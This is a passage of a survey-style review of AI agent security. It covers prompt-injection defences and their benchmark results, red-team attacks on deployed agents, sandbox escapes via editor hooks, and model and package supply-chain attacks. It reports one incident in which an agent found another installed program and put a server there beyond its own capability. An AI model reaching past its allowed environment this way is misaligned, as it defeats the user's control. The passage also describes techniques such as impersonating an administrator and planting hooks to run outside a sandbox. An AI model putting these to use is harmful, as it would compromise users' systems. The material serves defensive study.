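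The fixed attack also succeeded more often when the user's request was more open-ended. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do all the tasks on my list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precise requests. Ma and colleagues found that Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every group. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, so the agent presumably can't do what the user wanted. The shop's agent would have this problem if an employee told it to deal with whatever was in the inbox.

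Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent more closely. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes from the user's request and may update during the task. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
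|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most attacks, but it reduced the agent's utility by about two-fifths and required roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. The adaptive result is less informative, because the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that their rewording made the agent itself less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever version worked better in each setting, which would give an average success rate of about 4.8%. Ma and colleagues' stronger search reached 7.7% against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds products on this type of defence, but they acknowledge that one attack on one weak model doesn't prove that Progent is robust.

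### What CaMeL's policies cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues got much lower utility when they reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. Some runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

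| CaMeL setting | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Across both models, turning on CaMeL's policies cut successful attacks from 5 to 0 and completed tasks from 66 to 36. Without the policies, MiMo-v2.5 resisted 138 of the 141 attacks in which the agent's plan might already contain the tool calls the attacker needed. Five successful attacks are too few to measure the policies' benefit well. The attacks also weren't designed to exploit CaMeL without policies, so these results don't show that the policies are unnecessary.

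The gap between 77% and 37.5% has several possible causes. The rerun used different models and only banking tasks. Garby and colleagues also say that CaMeL's policies are strict enough to make many tasks impossible. TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies, had the same problem on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

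An agent can track the origin of data without losing this much utility. Garby and colleagues' own agent, which always enforces its policies but can use endorsement, completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model. Endorsement let two of 1,296 attacks succeed, so the agent gave up a little security for a large gain in utility.

### Why CaMeL does badly on another benchmark

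Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, seem to contradict these results. They tested CaMeL on DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark with tasks in file management, finance and telecoms customer service. They compared it with harnesses that their own system had designed for each combination of model and domain. These are the averages across five models:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
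|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. CaMeL trusts the user by design, so the 44.3% isn't evidence that its protection failed. A shop worried about dishonest customers would need another protection, such as a cap on refunds.

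The 31.1% success rate for indirect attacks is harder to explain, because CaMeL was designed to stop planted instructions. Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, where no attacks succeeded and utility was 41.0%, so the difference isn't due to different teams running the tests. On DecodingTrust-Agent, CaMeL's effect also varied by domain. It cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 49.1% to 20.6% in file management, left it unchanged at 37.1% in finance, and made almost no difference in telecoms.

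Policies probably account for part of this. CaMeL depends on policies that suit each tool, but Li and colleagues adapted it once and used the same version everywhere. They note that harmful actions in telecoms use ordinary customer-service tools. A policy that isn't specific to telecoms can't easily distinguish harmful uses of these tools from normal ones. The adapted version also relied on checks before and after each tool call, so it may not have reproduced everything CaMeL's own interpreter does.

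The benchmark also includes attacks outside CaMeL's threat model. Some indirect attacks put malicious text in a tool's description, which CaMeL's planning model reads as trusted input. In one finance task, such a description changed the user's order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell. Other attacks change a message's content but not its recipient, such as by making an agent email a scam to a client. Policies often allow such changes, as with the empty summary described earlier.

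The threat model therefore explains the result for direct attacks, but it is not yet known how much of the 31.1% comes from CaMeL itself. A useful test would be to run CaMeL's original code on this benchmark, with policies written for each domain, and to report the results for attacks through tool descriptions separately.

### Harnesses designed for one model and one job

EvoSafeHarness uses a language model to write a harness, test it on practice tasks, study the failures and revise it. A second model, which can't see the practice tasks, rejects rules that an attacker could avoid by renaming a file or rewording a request. When Li and colleagues removed this reviewer, the final harnesses' score on new tasks (utility minus attack success) was 19.5 points lower.

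The harness for the share-trading task compares the order with the user's request and refuses to sell because the user asked to buy, so it doesn't need to find the malicious text. Another finance harness allows the agent to sell an asset or pay an outside account, but blocks whichever action comes second because together they can drain a customer's savings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that customers sometimes sell assets to pay a bill, and that their test contained no such case.

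Across the benchmark, these harnesses reduced utility by only 3.3 percentage points. The comparison with CaMeL and Progent favours them, however, because Li and colleagues fitted each harness, but not the other defences, to its model and domain. The final test tasks were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the practice tasks. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, on a different benchmark and with one model. The attack's success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% after 16 attempts per task. Those percentages match 3 and 5 successes out of 28 tasks, so the test was small.

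A harness that works in one setting may be useless in another. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL allowed no attacks but completed no legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues' harness, designed for AgentDojo, also allowed no attacks but completed 75.0% of the tasks.

### Ready-made controls for coding agents

Most companies won't design a harness for every job. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether a company could give developers a coding agent with existing security controls already built in. The controls were a sandbox, a scanner for malicious add-ons and a ban on certain commands. Gore ran 23 simple tests on each agent and gave half a point for a partial pass.

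| Agent | Score without controls | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% |
| Pi, an open-source harness | 52.3% | 78.3% |

Claude Code and Codex were scored with a commercial filter for malicious text, which didn't improve either agent's results in the tests meant for the filter. It also wrongly flagged the add-on scanner as an attack, so Gore left the filter out of the Pi version.

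Gore tested whether each control worked at all, so many of the tests were direct requests for something the control should block. These scores are therefore not attack success rates, and passing is only weak evidence that a control would stop a determined attacker. Gore notes, for example, that an agent could get around the command ban by deleting files another way, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on everything the agent runs.

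An accident during the tests supports the case for a sandbox. Gore asked the unprotected Pi agent to install a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support tool servers, but the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that kept the agent out of other programs' folders would have prevented this, even though nobody had predicted it.

### Training the model to resist

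Developers have made models much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained against the company's own models, and reports that the latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

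Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give similarly low rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, the rate for Opus 5 would rise to about 24% after 200 attempts, but as with Opus 4.5, the real figure would probably be lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test it reports.

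Resisting planted instructions is different from refusing a malicious user. In Anthropic's comparison of agents, Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards refused malicious requests less often than any other model. A shop that chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection could still end up with one that is more likely to help a dishonest customer.

In a live test, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine built by Andon Labs. Both the model and the limits around it were weak. The Hacker News reports that GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for the same amount, and cancelled another customer's order. The machine's minimum price was only $0.50. Software that refused to sell below cost and let only the buyer cancel an order would have blocked all three actions, however persuasive the attacker was.

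### Whether the two kinds of protection add up

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues formally that training a model and restricting a system do different jobs. Suppose the shop's agent receives the same text twice, once from a manager who may approve refunds and once from a thief. A defence that checks only the text must treat both messages alike, so it either pays the thief or refuses the manager. The surrounding system has to supply the writer's identity. But permissions alone don't determine which of two permitted refunds the manager wants, so the agent also needs a model that understands the request.

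This argument assumes a model that might do anything, so it rules out guarantees but doesn't predict how often a well-trained model will fail. Li and colleagues give some idea of how the two protections combine in practice. They tested each model against 105 indirect attacks, with and without a harness designed for that model.

| Model | Successful attacks without the harness | With the harness | Reduction |
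|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 35 | 6 | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41 | 7 | 83% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 64 | 13 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 64 | 12 | 81% |

The harnesses removed a similar share of successful attacks from every model, although the figure for Sonnet 4.6 is based on only eight attacks. This is roughly what we would expect if the harness and the model's own resistance worked independently. For example, if a model obeys 2% of planted instructions and the harness stops 80% of the resulting actions, 0.4% of attacks succeed. The browser tests of Opus 5 also suggest that safeguards provide further protection beyond the model's own resistance. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. If those scenarios were independent, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes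 about 5% of the time.

When the model is better, the harness has fewer successful attacks to prevent. It prevented 52 on DeepSeek V4-Flash but only 7 on Sonnet 4.6. However, a better model doesn't necessarily lose less utility. On Sonnet 4.6, CaMeL prevented 4 of the 8 indirect attacks that succeeded without it, but lowered utility from 84.5% to 63.3%. Strict controls may not be worth that loss of utility when the model already resists most attacks, unless even one successful attack would be a disaster.

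A harness can also make up for a weaker model against planted instructions. GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 with their harnesses did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 without one. Harnesses were less effective against malicious users. Sonnet 4.6 without a harness carried out 2 of 105 direct attacks, while the other models with harnesses carried out between 5 and 34.

Adding a protection helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the existing ones. A builder might use a second copy of the agent's model to check incoming text, but that copy will tend to miss the attacks that fool the first. Li and colleagues' search kept such a checker in only two of its fifteen final harnesses, both for Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model. All fifteen harnesses checked the agent's actions.

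## Studies of agents as they are built and deployed

Experiments show what a protection can do when researchers install it, but not how many builders use it. Some researchers have therefore read the source code of published agents, and others have attacked deployed agents.

### The choices in 70 agent projects

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examines 70 agent projects. Hu found them by searching code-hosting sites and following references between projects, and closed the list on 23 March 2026. To be included, a project had to do more than pass a prompt to a model, and most had at least about 500 lines of code. All but three are open source, and six are official products of AI companies.

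AI agents did much of the initial reading, following written instructions. People then checked the evidence and assigned each project to a category. When reviewers rechecked 15 of the projects, they agreed with the original coding on 94% of the entries.

| Decision | Choice | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None: tools run directly on the host machine | 17% |
| Isolation | Separate process | 45% |
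| Isolation | Container | 31% |
| Isolation | WebAssembly sandbox | 7% |
| Audit | No record of security events | 40% |
| Audit | Basic logs | 35% |
| Audit | Structured records of who did what, and when | 20% |
| Audit | Records that reveal tampering | 5% |

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and network. WebAssembly is a format for code that can do only what the program running it allows. A separate process gives much weaker protection, because it normally has the same access to files as the user who started it. This suggests that 62% of the projects had little to stop a hijacked tool from reading the user's files.

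Tools and memory also affect exposure. Eight projects hard-coded their tools, and 24 used an internal registry that developers add tools to. Another 17 relied mainly on MCP or plugins, which make it easier to add tools from outside suppliers. For memory, only three projects relied on the model's context window alone, while 63 used files, databases or a combination of stores, so planted text could outlast a single conversation in many of these designs. Hu says permission checks range from none to one-off confirmation to policy rules, but doesn't count how many projects use each.

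Hu also reports that every project with containers had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the others. The accompanying statistics can't be right, so this is doubtful evidence that builders who take one precaution tend to take others. Hu measures association by lift, which is the share of projects with both features, s, divided by the product of the two features' separate shares. Each feature must be at least as common as the pair, so lift can't exceed s/s² = 1/s. For containers and policy engines, Hu gives s = 0.89 and a lift of 3.4, but the maximum would be 1.12. The pair also can't occur in 89% of projects if only 31% use containers. The lifts for two of the other three associations also far exceed this limit, so the simple frequencies are the more useful part of the study.

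### Thirteen coding agents

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers fewer agents in more detail. Rombaut studied 13 open-source coding agents, each fixed at one version, and tied every classification to a file and line of code. One person did the analysis with help from AI coding assistants. Rombaut later rechecked 296 claims against the code, confirming 267, correcting 19 and accepting 10 as minor simplifications.

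Five of the seven agents built mainly for automated benchmark tests run commands inside a container. None of the five agents designed for interactive use does this, and only one of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, has the operating system restrict what its commands can do.

| Interactive agent | Isolation | Approval of actions | Tools available to the model | Memory between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
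| Aider | None | User picks the files and reviews edits | None | Settings the user writes |
| Gemini CLI | None | Configurable rules for each tool | Can change during a session | Notes the model writes |
| OpenCode | None | User allows an action once or always | Can change during a session | Full session history |
| Cline | Snapshots for undoing file changes | User settings for each tool and type of command | Can change during a session | Rules the model writes |
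| Codex CLI | Operating-system sandbox | A second model scores the risk of each call | Reassembled for every request to the model | Facts extracted from past sessions |

This seems backwards, because a developer's laptop may hold source code and the keys to company systems, while a benchmark machine usually holds little worth stealing. Rombaut's explanation is that nobody would accept unattended tests without a sandbox. An interactive tool can instead rely on its user to notice problems, as Aider does. Cline's snapshots can restore a damaged file, but they can't undo a leak if the agent has sent a file to an outsider.

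In four of the five agents, the set of tools can change after the session starts, so a security review of the initial list may miss some tools. Cline and Gemini CLI also load instructions the model wrote in earlier sessions into the prompt, so poisoned instructions can enter it directly from memory.

One of the benchmark agents, Prometheus, comes closer to least privilege by giving each step of its work a different set of tools. The step that edits code gets five file tools, while the step that checks a fix can only run commands. Running commands is still a powerful ability, but not every step has it.

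Both studies cover mainly open-source software, and commercial agents may be designed differently. Rombaut left out Claude Code and Cursor because their code isn't published, and Hu covered Claude Code partly through a leaked copy. Source code shows which protections an agent supports, but not whether users turn them on.

### An agent as an operating system

Reading the code doesn't reveal whether a protection works, either. Hu labels the safety mechanisms of both Claude Code and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, "enterprise". Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) then attacked OpenClaw in 16 ways in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, and every attack succeeded.

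OpenClaw runs on its user's machine, works with the user's files, email and messaging accounts, and can install skills written by strangers. Between its release in November 2025 and the study in May 2026, it accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Pirch and colleagues chose agents of this kind because they consider coding agents more tightly controlled. Rombaut's results cast some doubt on that view for open-source coding agents.

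Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, because an attacker may have manipulated it. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core of the system, which decides what programs may do. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills correspond to the programs themselves. A good operating system protects its files even if a user tries to open them without permission, and Pirch and colleagues think an agent's software should do the same when the model misbehaves.

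The comparison helps identify what these agents lack:

- Processes: an operating system gives each running program its own memory, and programs exchange data only through explicit channels. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the results of every tool go into one shared context, where text from a malicious web page can influence the next tool call.
- Permissions: a phone app has to declare what it wants to access, and the user can refuse. A weather skill has no need to read email, but few agents can enforce such a rule. IronClaw, a security-focused agent, has only four broad permissions.
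- Privilege separation: a kernel checks access to files from a position that ordinary programs can't alter. The four agents check file access at the same level of privilege as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the check.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues chose the most popular agent on GitHub from each of four groups. OpenClaw represents agents with many features. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly sandboxes, and Nanobot keeps its main loop under 6,000 lines of code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a container that restricts file access and network traffic.

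The attacker either messaged the agent as someone allowed to talk to it or supplied a malicious skill. Each test began with a fresh copy of a virtual machine. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what the agent did to files and the network, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent, so the totals in the table differ.

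| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent runs tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
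| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on every agent tested. One let a user extract data from another user's sessions, and the other made the agent send messages to people it wasn't supposed to contact. If a shop ran its customer service on one of these agents, a customer could read other customers' conversations.

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most informative, because both run the same agent software and the same model. NemoClaw's wrapper stopped five attacks, including attempts to steal credentials and overwrite the agent's code. The other 11 still worked, including all five on the separation between users, skills and memory. This is as expected, because a container around the whole agent can't separate users inside it. The researchers used a different messaging service for NemoClaw, but that probably doesn't explain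 the pattern.

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. But Nanobot did at least as well, with seven of the 15 applicable attacks succeeding. This was partly because the researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, while mostly keeping the other agents' recommended settings.

The failures in supposedly protected agents often came from small mistakes. For example, OpenClaw's audit tool searches for a risky programming command but misses it when the opening bracket is on the next line.

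These results show what can happen but don't establish how often it does. Some of the failed attacks might also succeed with more attempts, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row in about 30% of tests ((2/3)³).

The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed rewording. With GPT-5.5, they could not extract another user's data within their attack budget. Better training may therefore make some attacks harder, but it didn't make up for most of the missing protections.

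### What known techniques could fix

Pirch and colleagues think established techniques could fix many of these weaknesses. Separate storage for each user would stop users from reading each other's sessions. A list of permitted contacts, enforced outside the model, would stop unwanted messages. Logs that programs can add to but not rewrite would preserve the evidence of an attack. A fixed register of tools would stop a malicious skill from replacing a trusted tool with its own.

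The tests support this argument for sandboxing. Only 2 of the 15 sandboxing attacks succeeded against the three agents that used a sandbox, while all 5 succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default. The case for separating users is less certain, because none of the four agents had a working form of user separation to test.

Pirch and colleagues also conclude that some abilities of agents are insecure by design. Their clearest example is that a model's input mixes instructions and data. Computers once had a similar problem, because attackers could place code in memory and get the machine to run it. Operating systems addressed this by marking areas of memory as either writable or executable. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so Pirch and colleagues fall back on tracking where data came from and checking tool calls outside the model.

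### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described what the team found in six months of testing, mostly on agents that people use through chat. When an agent was exploitable, the team typically saw the same four failures, each of which results from a design decision.

The most common failure was not controlling who could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so a colleague could act with that person's access. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking.

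The second failure was giving the agent a tool that could run any code. Builders often give agents a command line to avoid writing a separate tool for each task. But anyone who can influence the model's output may then be able to run commands too. A list of approved commands offers limited protection, because ordinary commands, such as those that run tests or install packages, can also execute an attacker's code. A second model reviewing these commands is likely to approve them because they look ordinary.

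An attacker may still be able to run code through an agent that has no command line by getting it to write the code to a file that the computer runs automatically, such as the settings for a new terminal window. NVIDIA advises builders to avoid command-line tools where possible and to let agents write only to a folder whose contents the computer won't execute. An agent that needs a command line should have few permitted commands and an isolated environment to run them in.

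Third, many agents could connect to any address on the internet. This lets an attacker send data out, or open a connection back to the machine to control it directly. Agents should be able to connect only to the few addresses their task needs. When an agent had such limits, NVIDIA's team had to attack through conversation with the model, which was slower and less reliable, and sometimes had to restart because the model had begun to refuse. Blocking traffic therefore made the model's refusals more useful, because the attacker could no longer get around them.

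The fourth failure was leaving passwords and keys where the agent could read them. Developers commonly store keys in a program's environment variables, which are settings held in memory. This is reasonable when only their own code runs there, but an agent with a command line can print those settings. Blocking outgoing traffic didn't fully solve the problem, because the team could persuade agents to reveal keys in their chat replies. NVIDIA recommends keeping keys in a separate secrets manager, which supplies them only to the process that needs them. Any credential a task requires should have narrow permissions and expire soon.

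The shop could apply all four controls without changing the model. A sealed refund tool that serves only verified customers would cover most of them, and the shop would also need to block the agent's other outgoing traffic.

NVIDIA's account is useful because it comes from people who tried to break real agents, but it doesn't establish how common the failures are. The company doesn't say how many agents it tested or how it chose them, and its list describes only those that proved exploitable. NVIDIA also makes NemoClaw, which provides some of the controls the company recommends. Like the other studies here, the account includes no count of attacks by criminals on agents in everyday use.

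### Limits the operating system enforces

The protection NVIDIA's team encountered most often was a prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The team defeated these measures by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the system, leading the agent towards a secret in small steps, and hiding harmful actions inside normal work. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the attackers remote control.

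An operating system decides whether a program may open a file by checking its permissions, so a persuasive story makes no difference. It can also enforce limits that the agent's harness can't. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, explains the difference. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a project's tests:

1. The harness checks the request, sees an approved command and allows it.
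2. The command starts another program, which an attacker has hidden among the tests.
3. That program tries to read the developer's private keys.

The harness checked only the first request and can't control what the second program does. A sandbox enforced by the operating system follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. It covers every program started inside it, so it can block the attempt to read the keys.

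NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory for coding agents: no network connections to arbitrary sites, no writing outside the project folder, and no changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. It also recommends running the agent's sandbox in a virtual machine with a separate kernel, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to escape the sandbox.

These limits restrict access to files and network connections but don't check whether a permitted action is legitimate. If the shop's agent may use the payment service, the operating system can't distinguish a deserved refund from a fraudulent one, so the refund tool still needs its own cap and checks.

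### Why approval prompts wear people out

Many agents ask the user before doing anything risky. NVIDIA warns that developers who have to keep returning to the screen to approve actions may stop reading the requests. Pirch and colleagues expect the same problem, because phone users already tend to grant apps more access than the apps need.

If one request in 1,000 is hostile, a developer who approves every request without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Each harmless request also makes the next one seem less worth reading. Neither NVIDIA nor Pirch and colleagues measured how quickly attention declines, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

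One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users approve an action permanently, as OpenCode does. NVIDIA rejects this for actions that break the sandbox's rules, because an attacker could later reuse an approval that the user gave for a harmless purpose. It proposes four levels of control:

1. The company blocks access to the most sensitive files, and users can't override the block.
2. The agent may read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files.
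3. The company permits a few specific actions outside the folder, such as reading one particular key.
4. Everything else requires the user's approval each time.

With this arrangement, most routine work needs no prompt, and the most dangerous actions don't depend on the user's judgement. The remaining requests should be rare enough for people to read. The shop could do the same by paying small refunds automatically within a daily limit, refusing any payment to a new account, and sending unusual cases to an employee.

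### Where to draw the boundary

A sandbox can work as intended and still fail to contain a coding agent when software outside the sandbox reads what the agent has produced. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on this weakness.

NVIDIA's January guidance describes one way this can happen. Many coding tools support hooks, which are commands that run automatically after events such as the user submitting a prompt. The files that define hooks are often in the project folder, where the sandbox allows the agent to write, so an attacker can use text to get the agent to add a hook. The agent stays inside the sandbox, but the developer's editor, which runs outside it, then reads the file and executes the command with the developer's full permissions.

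This is another confused deputy problem. The editor trusts files in the project folder as the developer's own, but the agent can now write them too. A stronger sandbox for the agent wouldn't help if the editor still ran whatever was in the folder.

Builders therefore need to list the programs that act on an agent's output, as well as the files and networks the agent can reach directly. They can put those programs inside the sandbox, as NVIDIA recommends for the whole editor and everything it starts. If a program has to stay outside, they can prevent the agent from writing the files that program executes, or have someone check those files before they run. Blocking the files is difficult because hooks, add-ons and connections to tool servers may each use different ones, and an update to the editor can introduce more.

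The same mistake is possible without any code. Suppose the shop's agent has no access to the bank but writes a daily list of refunds, and an accounting program outside the sandbox pays everything on the list. An attacker who controls the list can take the shop's money without escaping the sandbox. The accounting program would have to check each refund against the shop's own orders before paying it.

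## Studies of the pipelines that build and serve models

The shop's agent depends on files that other people wrote, including the model, the software packages around it and any tools the shop adds. An attacker who tampers with one of these files can run code when the shop installs or loads it, without having to email the agent. Each stage of the pipeline has a setting that makes such an attack easier or harder.

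| Stage | Risky setting | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Outsiders can add to the training set | Builders train on a fixed copy that they have checked |
| Training code | The loader runs code from the model's repository | The loader refuses such code |
| Packages | The installer takes the newest version | Builders fix exact versions or wait before taking new ones |
| Model files | Pickle format | Safetensors format |
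| Build servers | Permanent, broad credentials and shared caches | Short-lived, narrow credentials and separate caches |
| Serving | The server answers anyone, without a login | The server answers only a private network or logged-in users |
| Third-party tools | A tool can change after approval and use whatever the agent can | The shop fixes the version and limits the tool's access |

The data stage matters most to a business that trains its model on data from strangers. If a shop trains on customer emails, for example, any customer can write part of the training set. Outsiders can rarely measure this risk because companies seldom publish their training data, but researchers can count model files, packages and servers, which are often public.

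### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why opening a pickle file can be dangerous. The file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of the instructions are routine, such as adding an item to a list, but one kind fetches a Python function by name and another calls that function with values from the file. An attacker can therefore write a file that fetches the function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command of their choice. If the file holds a model, the command runs while the model is loading.

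Safetensors is a format from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It stores a model's numbers in a fixed layout and contains no code to run. This protects only the file of numbers. Some models also need custom Python code, and settings such as *trust_remote_code* let the loader run it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) warns that a platform's reputation or a high download count may lead people to ignore warnings about such code.

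Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file, so some of these repositories probably offer a safe copy as well. Hugging Face has an automatic conversion tool, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that some developers had trouble loading the converted models or saw them perform worse.

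The 9.3% figure measures how common the format is, not the frequency of attacks. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files and labelled only 21 of them unsafe. Qin and colleagues classified all 21 as harmless in their own tests. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Scanners of this kind mostly look at which functions a file fetches, but a legitimate model may need the same function as an attack.

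Developers can use a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall's loader failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a model file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then judges what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test set themselves, so others should repeat the test. Developers who can use the safetensors format don't need to judge what the functions in a model file are for.

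### Fixed package versions

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing code that steals credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process.

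The attack didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container, because the container used fixed package versions that didn't include the compromised ones. The product and the attack were the same for other users, so this is fairly good evidence that using fixed versions matters.

A builder also has to fix versions in a way that an attacker can't change. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers who compromised Trivy redirected 76 of 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on, so anyone who requested a particular label could have received malicious code. A commit hash can't be redirected because it identifies the exact contents of a version. But when versions are fixed, security updates don't arrive until someone chooses to install them.

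### How the TanStack attack worked

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes how the attacker did it:

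1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside copy of the project. An automated job that measured the size of the code ran the proposed version without anyone's approval.
2. The attacker's code saved malicious files in a cache that TanStack's release job also used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job restored the malicious files, and they took a short-lived publishing token from its memory and used it to publish the packages.

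The size-measuring job's developer had recognised the trust boundary and tried to give outside code read-only access. But that setting didn't restrict saving to the cache, because GitHub used a separate credential for it. TanStack stresses that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

Anyone who installed an affected version ran malware that searched their machine for credentials. Two of the machines belonged to OpenAI employees. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the malware took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered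 its software.

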